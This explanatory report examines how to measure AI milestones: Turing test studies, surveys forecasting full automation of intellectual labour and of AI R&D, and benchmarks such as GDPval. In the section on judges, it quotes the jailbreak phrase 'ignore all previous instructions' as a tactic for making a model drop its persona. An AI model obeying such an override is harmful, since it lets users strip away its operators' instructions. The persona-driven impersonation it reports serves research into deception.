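# Measuring AI Milestones: the Turing Test, Automation of All Intellectual Labour, and Automation of AI R&D

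## What are the three milestones, and what makes one measurable?

For more than seventy years, researchers have argued about when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human beings and how anyone would know that it had. Much of the argument is about milestones, events that would show that AI has reached a stated level of ability. People who ask when advanced AI will arrive usually have one of three milestones in mind. The first is passing the Turing test, which means passing for a person in a written conversation. The second is AI becoming able to do all intellectual labour, the work that people do mainly with their minds. The third is AI taking over AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of building better AI. All three go by names such as "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which makes them easy to confuse. But a machine could reach one decades before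 another, and checking each one takes a different kind of evidence.

### The Turing test

The British mathematician Alan Turing opened "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950) with the question of whether machines can think, then set it aside because "think" was too hard to define. He replaced it with what he called the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. Turing asked how the interrogator would fare if a machine took the man's part. Later experimenters mostly dropped the man-or-woman question. The Turing test is an experiment in which a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a human.

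The Turing test was appealing because conversation can cover many subjects. A judge can ask for a poem, a sum or an opinion about the weather, so a program that can do only one thing should soon fail. The test is also of practical interest because a machine that passes can impersonate people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, now pass some versions of it. *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), argues that this clearly shows the test cannot measure general ability, and that in practice it often shows how easy it is to fool people.

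### All intellectual labour

Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted a test closer to useful work. In "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!" (2005), he proposed the employment test, under which AI reaches human level when programs can do the jobs people ordinarily do. The share of those jobs that programs can do acceptably measures progress. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, similarly defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

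The word "most" allows for work that people still do better. It is also unclear whether OpenAI meant to include manual work. Morris and colleagues point out that the company closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests that it did not. A stricter milestone, the automation of all intellectual labour, removes both doubts. It is reached when AI can do every task that people do mainly with their minds, at least as well and as cheaply as they do. This is narrower than Nilsson's test, because it excludes plumbing and surgery, and harder to reach than OpenAI's, because failing at a single task is enough to miss it. People care about this milestone because many of them earn a living from intellectual work, and nobody can say with confidence what would happen to wages if machines could do all of it for less.

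### AI research and development

The argument for watching AI R&D goes back to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and the new machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

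Good began with a machine that is better at everything, but his loop only needs a machine that can do AI research. The automation of AI R&D is the point at which AI progress would continue with little or no loss of speed if the human researchers left. Anything below that is partial automation, which is a matter of degree, and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has proposed thresholds for it. Forecasters use similar definitions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the milestone "Superhuman AI Researcher", which is reached roughly when a company would rather keep its automated researchers and fire all the human ones than employ the best human team in the world without AI.

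AI R&D is intellectual labour, so automating all intellectual labour would also automate AI R&D. The reverse does not hold, because an AI that can run a research laboratory might still be bad at other intellectual work, such as divorce law.

Researchers and forecasters disagree about whether the loop would run as fast as Good thought. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Some were asked about a version of Good's argument, which holds that if AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Other forecasters are more doubtful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study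 of the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8%. When asked to suppose that AI systems beat human researchers at month-long projects, forecasters raised the figure to 18%.

### How the wording moves the date

AI Impacts, the research project behind the 2023 survey, has asked AI researchers since 2016 when machines will outperform people at everything. It uses two questions. One is about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other is about "full automation of labour", which arrives when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions cover physical work and include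 the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

The two dates are not close together, although they should be, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, and the last comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the newest survey.

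| Survey taken in | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In the 2023 survey, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. These dates are the years when the average curve reaches 50%, so they are not a typical researcher's forecasts.

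Grace and colleagues say that they do not know what accounts for the gap. Different groups answered the two questions in 2023, 1,714 people for tasks and 774 for occupations, but this is unlikely to explain it because the survey software assigns questions at random, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would go on without major disruption. The question about occupations came after several others about particular jobs, and thinking through a surgeon's day may make full automation seem further off. In an earlier preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) also suspected that some people had read "automation" as adoption despite the instruction. The suspicion is reasonable, because even a review of the forecasting literature, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes the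 occupations question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

Smaller changes in wording also affect the forecasts. Half of the respondents were given a probability and named the year when high-level machine intelligence would reach it. Their answers put the 50% point 17 years away. The other half were given a year and estimated the probability, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away.

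AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that writers had reported the earlier date, for tasks, far more widely than the later date.

AI Impacts published the 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in 2026, but respondents answered it in December 2024, before the rapid progress of the following two years. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks that it probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies. In a November 2026 forecast for AI R&D alone, Lifland and colleagues expected their Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. They are different people with newer evidence, so the difference in milestones explains only part of the gap between 2027 and 2042.

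Researchers disagree about what has already happened. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an online poll of 103 researchers that the outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026. In the poll, 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 26.2% said that AI capable of improving itself does, while others expected these developments years from now, if ever. The sample is small, so the difference between the two figures is only about four people.

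### Measuring what systems can do

In 1950, Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a question about how they perform, and this is still the usual starting point. Morris and colleagues defend this approach in their first principle for defining AGI, which is to focus on capabilities rather than processes. They argue that whether a machine thinks is an interesting question but separate from what it can do, which is easier to measure and more important for judging its effects. Scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness or understanding in a machine, so nobody could test whether a machine met a definition that required either.

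A familiar objection to measuring capabilities is that a machine may do the right thing in the wrong way. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to need intelligence, a programmer passes it by a mechanical method, and everyone then decides that the test never needed intelligence. Chess is an example. People hoped to learn whether computers could reason, and chess was easy to score, but a program can win by searching through moves without any general ability to reason. Chess was a proxy, an easily measured substitute for what people wanted to know. A chess score is a valid measure of skill at chess but not of general reasoning, where validity means how well a measurement captures what the tester is after. The objection is therefore more a warning about which capabilities to measure than a case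 against measuring them.

Much AI testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare systems. A benchmark gives a continuous measure, such as 62% of tasks solved, whereas a milestone in the strict sense is pass or fail. Continuous measures show progress long before a milestone is reached, but somebody still has to decide which score counts as reaching it. Morris and colleagues prefer a series of levels to a single threshold. They rate systems by performance (how well they do) and generality (how wide a range of tasks they do it on). A "Competent" AGI does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, an "Exceptional" one reaches the 99th, and a superhuman one outperforms everybody. In September 2023 they placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the level below these,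 "Emerging", where a system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.

Existing definitions of AGI are also far apart on the ladder. Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's charter with the Exceptional level, and several other well-known definitions with the Competent level. People who use different definitions can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

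### Five criteria

A milestone is measurable to the extent that it has a clear pass rule, gives a valid measurement, takes little time and money to test, can't be passed by a trick or a fluke, and lets outsiders check the result. Few candidates do well on all five. Second Thoughts applied a similar but shorter list to its own proposals and found that only two seemed to qualify: acing the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for students, and doing the laundry in a stranger's house.

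A pass rule specifies in advance who judges, on which tasks, and what result is good enough. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it can turn it into $1,000,000 within several months. The outcome would be hard to dispute, but Morris and colleagues object that making a profit is only a small part of valuable work, and that an AI which pursues nothing else may do harm. Definitions of AGI as the ability to do "the cognitive tasks that people can typically do" describe the right goal but leave open which tasks and which people.

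Tests tend to be less valid when testers choose tasks that are easy to score. GPT-4 passed the bar exam, yet according to Second Thoughts it lacked the memory and the reliable extended reasoning that a practising lawyer needs. Unlike an exam paper, a client's problem doesn't contain everything the lawyer has to consider. Morris and colleagues therefore ask for ecological validity, meaning tasks that resemble what people value in real life, even if that means giving up automatic scoring.

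Measurement can be slow. Timing a skilled person on a month-long programming project takes a month and yields one data point. The AI systems being tested may change in the meantime, so even a sound measurement can describe a system that nobody uses any more.

A fluke can satisfy any milestone of the form "AI does this for the first time". Read literally, *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* met the milestone "a computer writes a published book" in 1984, with 120 pages of stories, aphorisms and poems by a simple program called Racter. A typical sentence is "Happily and sloppily a skipping jackal watches an aloof crow". The publisher was selling the novelty of a computer author, and Racter had none of the abilities that people had assumed a writer must have. A better milestone would require a system to repeatedly produce writing that readers would value without knowing who wrote it.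 A developer can also game a milestone by tuning a system to the test. This can happen unintentionally if solutions to published tasks end up in the model's training data.

Measuring AI on real work has a further problem, which Second Thoughts calls self-pollution. Suppose we measure AI by the share of open requests on public software projects that it can handle. Once AI can handle a type of request, people use it to clear those requests, so the ones still open are those it cannot handle. The score stays near zero however good the systems become. Counting the closed requests that AI handled avoids this problem, but the figure arrives late and is of little use for judging any particular model.

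The milestones also differ in who can examine the evidence. Anyone with volunteers and a chat window can repeat a Turing test, but the best evidence on AI R&D is inside the companies. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a case from November 2026, in which four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to estimate how fast AI development there was moving. METR published its conclusions, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which one of its founders called proprietary and potentially useful to competitors. Critics had already asked whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's staff could examine data that no outsider had seen before, but everyone else has to decide how far to trust METR.

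## Has a machine passed the Turing test?

Some language models have passed the Turing test under the rules that researchers use most often. In text chats of five to fifteen minutes, ordinary people cannot reliably tell these models from humans if the models are told what sort of person to imitate. Nobody seems to have run longer tests with expert judges on a recent model, so it is unknown whether one would pass. Turing left many of the rules open, and much of the argument over whether machines have passed is about which rules to use.

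### How a three-party test works

The main evidence comes from the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen, who released their first results in 2025. In their paper *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), a judge exchanged messages with two "witnesses" at once, a person and an AI. The judge saw a split screen that looked like a messaging app, with one conversation on each side. The judge wrote first to each witness, then they took turns, with at most 300 characters per message. Neither witness could see the other's conversation, and both tried to convince the judge that they were the human. The software delayed the AI's replies according to their length, because instant answers would have revealed which witness was the AI. After five minutes at most, the judge said which witness was human, how confident they were and why.

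The AI's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it as the human. A judge who cannot tell the two witnesses apart can only guess, and will pick the AI half the time on average, so 50% is the natural pass mark.

In the simpler two-party version, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is a person or a machine. A score of 50% is harder to interpret here, because a judge may be trusting enough to call every witness human or suspicious enough to call every witness a machine. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) describes "Human or Not?", an online game that about 1.5 million people played in two-minute chats. Players identified the chatbots correctly 60% of the time, but this result is also hard to interpret because human players could pretend to be chatbots.

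Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes, which means an error rate of at least 30%. Temtsin and colleagues point out that this was a forecast, not a pass mark. Turing did not propose 50% either. The organisers of a 2014 event nevertheless relied on the 30% figure when they announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Judges who err only 30% of the time can clearly tell some difference between the machine and a person. Very crude programs also come close to 30%. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules, fooled Jones and Bergen's online judges in 27% of its games.

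Turing asked whether an interrogator would go wrong as often with a machine as with a man who pretends to be a woman in a game against a woman. To use this as the pass mark, experimenters also have to run the man-and-woman game and count how often the men fool the interrogator. Most skip this step and use a pass mark of 50% instead.

### Results with short chats

Jones and Bergen ran their five-minute test on two groups, 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected data. Each participant played four rounds as judge and four as human witness, and the experiments produced 1,023 games in total. With instructions to play a particular character, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was picked as the human 73% of the time and Meta's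 LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Judges picked ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model without a character to play, 21% of the time.

The table gives the win rates for each group, along with those from a later experiment in which every game lasted fifteen minutes.

| AI witness | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
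| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

The persona made a large difference. All the language models received a basic prompt telling them they were about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. It also contained the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt added the character of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without it, GPT-4.5's overall win rate fell from 73% to 36% and LLaMa's from 56% to 38%. The models could evidently write like such a person, but asking them to seem human was not enough to make them do so.

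Jones and Bergen think a model that needs a script still deserves the credit for passing, because every program needs some instructions and a language model with none would admit to being an AI. This is a fair argument, but it doesn't settle how much of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the script. They had tried five prompts on seven models in an exploratory study and kept the combinations that worked best.

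A machine passes if the experiment fails to show that judges can spot it, which can also happen because the experiment is small or the judges aren't paying attention. ELIZA was included to check for inattention, and judges in both groups identified it far more often than chance would predict, so they were at least trying. LLaMa's pass among the students is still weak. It won 49 of 108 games, which would also fit a true win rate as low as 36%. The result for GPT-4.5 is much firmer, because its win rate was above 50% in both groups by more than chance can explain.

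Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more than half the time. They were comparing each witness with their own idea of how people and chatbots write, and GPT-4.5 matched their idea of a person better than the actual person did. A commenter on *AGI When?*, a page on the prediction-market site Manifold, objected that a sensible judge should never pick the AI more than half the time, since tossing a coin would do better. But the judges did not know that they were doing worse than chance. The human witnesses also had no character to play. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as the model if someone had told them, too, to act like an introverted 19-year-old and use slang.

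Five minutes is short, and the median conversation contained only eight messages. For the fifteen-minute experiment, Jones and Bergen recruited another 205 people from Prolific and replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, with GPT-5. Conversations were nearly three times as long, and both models still passed. LLaMa's results are the easiest to compare because it had the same persona and the same kind of judges in both experiments. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%. With about 150 games in each experiment, a drop of that size could easily be due to chance, but more time may help judges a little.

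### A pass in Finnish

Models are most proficient in English, and Jones and Bergen's judges were in the United States. For *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-party test of ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish in May 2026. They expected the machine to fail. Finnish makes up much less of models' training text than English does, and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written standard. Each participant judged one game while acting as a human respondent in another, and judges had to ask at least three questions before giving a final verdict.

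Of the 36 judges who finished, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine, and 3 were so unsure that the researchers counted them as undecided. This is almost exactly what guessing would produce. But with so few games, the result would also fit judges who are right about two-thirds of the time, and the study didn't include a weak program like ELIZA to check that the judges could catch a bad imitation. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions each.

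Segersven and Henttonen also addressed the question of who deserves credit for the prompt by describing the experiment to the model and asking it to write the instructions itself. The model's instructions described a casual Finn aged 18 to 35 who writes short, slightly careless messages, forgets details and does not know everything. This persona is close to the one Jones and Bergen reached by trial and error. A newer model can therefore work out what a convincing person sounds like, at least when asked to do so as a separate task. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed a clue that judges might have used.

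The judges' explanations show how the model passed. In 23 of the exchanges, a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Two of those judgements were right, fifteen were wrong and six were undecided. The judges knew Finnish well but had an outdated idea of what a machine could do with it. A model that passes in one community may still fail in another. Segersven and Henttonen recount an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model handled the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

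### A failure under Turing's own rules

Temtsin and colleagues argue that nobody who claimed a pass had followed Turing's instructions, and they tried to follow them at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. They put the judge and the human witness in separate rooms, trained everyone on the chat software beforehand and set no time limit. They excluded computer science and philosophy students and staff from the game with the computer, because Turing had said in 1952 that the judges should not be experts on machines. They also ran the man-and-woman game, with different participants, to get the pass mark that Turing described.

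Judges correctly identified the machine, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of 37 games. In the game between a man and a woman, they were right in 16 of 37 (43%), so the men succeeded slightly more often than not. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that claims that machines have passed the test are premature.

The table sets the three studies side by side.

| | Jones and Bergen | Segersven and Henttonen | Temtsin and colleagues |
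|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4.5, GPT-5, LLaMa-3.1-405B | ChatGPT 5.2 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Judges | US students and paid online participants | Finnish volunteers, online | New Zealand university members, in a laboratory |
| Length | Up to 5 minutes, later 15 | 30 to 100 minutes, about 5 questions | No limit, 14 minutes on average |
| Author of the persona | Researchers | The model | Researchers |
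| Pass mark | 50% | 50% | Men's success in the man-and-woman game |
| Judges who were right | 27% to 44%, depending on the model | 47% | 97% |

The studies tested different machines, which can explain their different results. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023 and is older than every model that passed. The most similar machine in Jones and Bergen's experiments was GPT-4o without a persona, which judges identified as a machine in 79% of games. Jones and Bergen also cite earlier three-party tests in which judges identified older language models more than 90% of the time. In all the three-party studies, then, models of the GPT-4 generation were fairly easy to spot, at least without a good persona. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that their result may hold for other language models because progress has become incremental. The results for GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 are evidence against this.

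The model's instructions may also explain part of the difference. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to act as a student at the university and make frequent grammatical mistakes, but also to answer "in formal language". That may have removed the cue that worked best elsewhere, since slang helped the models in California and colloquial Finnish misled the judges in Finland. The prompt also told the model to wait before answering. A language model normally can't delay its own replies, so unless the chat software added a pause, the speed of the answers could have exposed it.

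Temtsin and colleagues put more weight on time, and suspect that machines passed earlier tests because the time limits were short. Their own data offer little support for this. The length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right, although there was only one wrong answer in the computer game, so the data could hardly have shown a relationship. Their judges took 14 minutes on average to decide about the computer, and Jones and Bergen's judges did no better than chance even with 15 minutes.

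Using Turing's pass mark, which comes from the man-and-woman game, instead of the simpler one would not have changed the verdict on GPT-4-Turbo, and probably not on GPT-4.5. Men fooled the judge in 57% of games, which is within the range of chance around 50%. If that figure held for other groups of people, GPT-4.5 would have been well above it, while GPT-5 at 59% and LLaMa at 56% would have been close to it.

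The quality of the judging remains uncertain. A student who has come to a laboratory, practised with the software and can take as long as they like may try harder than someone doing an online task for a small payment. Repeating the New Zealand protocol with a newer model and a better persona could test this, but nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

### Deception and gullible judges

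Even if a model passed every one of these tests, critics would still say it had shown only that people are easy to fool. People readily attribute understanding to simple programs, a tendency called the ELIZA effect after a 1960s program whose users did so. Jones and Bergen's results partly bear this out, since nearly a quarter of the judges who talked to ELIZA took it for the human. But some of those judges, including one who said an AI would not be so rude, ruled out a machine because ELIZA did not resemble the polite, helpful chatbots they knew.

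How judges used their time also supports the critics. Turing imagined an interrogator who asks about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, judges made small talk in 61% and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were mostly about writing style and the flow of conversation. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or tried a "jailbreak", a message such as "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to make a model drop its role. Few judges tried either tactic, and those who did may have been better judges anyway.

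Defenders of the test reply that a machine cannot pass a three-party test just by seeming plausible, because the judge compares it with a human witness and must find it at least as convincing. They also value the judge's freedom to ask anything, since nobody can prepare answers to questions made up on the spot, whereas a benchmark's published questions can be gamed. Ng (2026), a machine-learning researcher, makes the same argument in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, although he otherwise thinks that the original test has outlived its use.

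Letting judges ask anything prevents a model from passing by memory, but people can still tune its conversational style, which most judges relied on. Eugene Goostman's designers gave it the age and nationality of someone whose gaps in knowledge and English a judge might forgive. The persona prompts made a similar adjustment with better technology. Free questioning guards against this only if judges ask questions that can't be answered with style alone, and most judges in these experiments didn't.

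Deception is worth measuring for its own sake, because a model that can pass for a person in a short chat can also be useful for fraud and political manipulation. Careless judges are the right ones for measuring this risk, since many victims will be careless too. But as a measure of general ability, the test can overstate or understate what a system can do. An AI could do most people's jobs and still fail because of one odd verbal habit. A system that answers every question instantly and correctly will also look like a machine, so it has to hide what it knows. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, some of the most reliable verdicts came from judges who noticed that a witness did not know something an AI would know.

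### Stricter tests

Several people have proposed versions of the test that leave less room for luck and careless judging. The longest-running attempt was the Loebner prize, a yearly contest held from 1991 to 2019. Each year the best chatbot won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars, regardless of how convincing it was. According to Temtsin and colleagues, the rules also offered a silver medal and $25,000 for a program that fooled half the judges in a three-party test, and a gold medal and $100,000 for one that also passed with a robot body. No program won silver or gold. Conversations lasted between 5 and 25 minutes over the years. According to Ng, the contest showed that imitating human typing errors could matter more than intelligence for fooling the judges.

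The Loebner Prize ended before the models that might have won its silver medal existed, so Metaculus closed its question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* as "Ambiguous". GPT-4.5 reached the 50% mark under broadly similar conditions, so it might well have won.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor have a bet on a harder version. Kurzweil says that a computer will pass by the end of 2029, Kapor says that none will, and $20,000 is at stake for charity. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates, a computer and three people, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews in a single trial. The computer has to meet two conditions:

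- At least two of the three judges declare it human.
- When the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The ranking is a useful safeguard because even a generous judge who declares all four candidates human cannot rank them all first. The people taking part may not use AI, but both they and the computer may invent their life stories. A session consists of at least three trials, though the published rules let a committee decide details such as how many the computer must pass.

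Kurzweil can call for a session before 2029 if he finds the money for it, so he has had the chance to claim an early win. He did not take Eugene Goostman as grounds for one. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. Forecasters think that he will probably win. In October 2025 the Metaculus community gave him an 85% chance on a question by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*

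Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) sets a stricter test. "Long" means at least two consecutive hours of conversation. "Informed" means that the judges and the human witnesses all have expert knowledge of AI and how it tends to fail. "Adversarial" means that they are all doing their best to expose the machine. A two-hour adversarial Turing test is also one of several conditions in Metaculus' question about the arrival of general AI.

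The passing score, however, is surprisingly low. At least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, the AI only has to seem more human than the least convincing one to half the judges. It could therefore pass even if the judges overall found it less human than most of the witnesses. In October 2025, the median forecast for a pass was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

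There is no sign that anyone has run either of these tests on a model released in 2026. The experiments that models have passed used GPT-5, ChatGPT 5.2 and older systems, all released before 2026. A Manifold market on a "high quality" Turing test was still open in May 2026, more than a year after the San Diego results became public. Commenters there thought such a test needed AI experts as judges, people with science doctorates as the human witnesses, and hours for each interview. By those standards, the existing results are weak evidence either way. They show that lay judges cannot spot the machine in a short conversation, but an expert with two hours and a few good jailbreaks may do much better.

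In January 2026 Ng proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" that does not require the AI to imitate a human. The candidate is either an AI or a skilled professional with an internet-connected computer. A judge designs several days of work for the candidate, who might, for example, train as a call-centre operator and then answer calls, receiving feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the professional. Developers cannot tune a model to the tasks, because the judge invents them and keeps them secret beforehand. Nobody has to guess who is human, so using slang or making typing errors does not help the AI pass.

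Ng's article proposes a test but reports no trial of it. He also leaves much to the judge, such as which job to set and how skilled the professional should be. An AI that answers calls as well as an experienced operator has passed a test of call-centre work, but the judge would have to set many other jobs before concluding that it could do intellectual labour in general.

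## What would show that AI can do all intellectual labour?

No test can show directly that AI can do every intellectual task, because nobody can list every task. Testers can only measure how much of a sample of work AI can do, then judge what the result implies about the rest. In 2025, two groups tested AI on samples of professional work and got very different results. By the middle of 2026, the same model scored 85% on one group's test and 6% on the other's.

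### What a sample can prove

The claim that AI can do all intellectual labour is easy to refute and hard to confirm. It is false if AI consistently does even one kind of intellectual work worse than people, while each success shows only that AI can do one more task. Even after a long run of successes, AI might still fail at a rate too low for the sample to reveal.

The rule of three, a shortcut in statistics, estimates how high AI's failure rate could still be after a test with no failures. Suppose AI fails a fraction p of all tasks and a tester draws n tasks at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester sees none, the usual practice is to rule out any p that would make this chance smaller than 5%, which leaves a maximum p of about 3/n. With no failures in 300 tasks, the true failure rate could therefore still be about 1%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000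 tasks without a failure. If each task took a professional one day, producing the human work for comparison would take about twelve years of one person's work.

The rule also assumes that the tester draws at random from a full list of tasks, and no such list exists. Testers leave out work that is hard to turn into a test item or to score, such as a negotiation or a project that takes a year, so we can't estimate from their samples how often AI would fail at such work.

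In practice, one bad result does not refute the claim that AI can do all intellectual labour. People also sometimes fail at tasks they can do, and graders make mistakes, so a convincing refutation needs the AI to fail repeatedly at something people can do.

### From tasks to jobs

An AI that succeeds at most tasks may still be unable to do most jobs. Suppose a job has 20 tasks and AI has an independent 95% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing the whole job is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 90% per task the figure is 12%, and at 99% it is 82%. To complete the whole job 95% of the time, AI would have to complete each task about 99.7% of the time.

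This makes the limits of sampling more serious. An AI could get a perfect score on 300 tasks and still have a 1% failure rate, which would mean failing at least one task in almost one in five jobs of 20 tasks.

Real failures are not independent. If most of them come from one weakness, such as misreading handwriting, they will be concentrated in jobs that involve handwriting, and AI will complete more of the other jobs than the calculation suggests. But an early mistake can also ruin all the work that follows. People get tasks wrong too and keep their jobs, because they or their colleagues usually notice in time. An AI that could catch and repair its own mistakes would not need to get 99.7% of tasks right on its first attempt.

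### What a definition has to settle

Before drawing a sample, testers need to define the milestone. Does AI have to do separate tasks or whole occupations? Must it match an average worker or a top expert? Must it cost no more than a person? Is it enough that AI could do the work, or must employers be using it? Do new tasks count, or only those that people do today?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, answered most of these questions for a forecast in spring 2026. The table compares its definition of AGI, given in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), with the definitions in the AI Impacts surveys.

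| Choice | Forecasting Research Institute | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks or occupations | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Every task in one question, every occupation in another |
| Physical work | Excluded | Included |
| Human standard | 90th-percentile professional, at the 2025 level of performance | "Human workers", with no level given |
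| Cost | Up to five times that of human labour | Lower than that of human labour |
| Ability or use | AI must be on sale, but employers need not have adopted it | Feasibility, not adoption |
| New tasks | Not specified | Not specified |

The institute's definition requires higher quality than AI Impacts' but allows AI to fail at some tasks and cost more. In an occupation with 20 equally common tasks, AI could fail at two and still qualify, so every occupation might still need some people. Few employers would replace a worker with a system that costs five times as much. AGI as the institute defines it could arrive well before the automation of all intellectual labour.

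Neither definition covers new tasks, although the work that people pay for keeps changing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports shifting demand for freelance services and new combinations of skills. Both companies stand to benefit if people believe that AI creates work. If they are right, though, a list of tasks from 2025 will gradually stop matching the work people do for a living. AI might then be able to do all the intellectual labour of 2025 while people are paid for work that did not exist then.

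The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it does, the experts' median year for its arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, so the experts' overall median year is somewhat later than 2050.

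Strictly, the question was when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, so a vote would settle it rather than a test. A footnote in the same article defines AGI differently, as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks", with no limit on cost. The panel may also be underestimating the speed of progress. Its median forecasts for the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. A model reached three hours and six minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

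### GDPval

OpenAI built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to measure what AI can do at work before the effects show up in economic statistics. It covers the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US output. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the mainly digital occupations that pay the most in total wages, for a total of 44. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a price quote for a client. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm compiles a report on an insurance claim. The average task takes a professional about seven hours.

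The scores come from a subset of 220 tasks. Experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked unlabelled pieces of work by a person and by AI. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from AI, because Claude's output was often in the first person and Grok's occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

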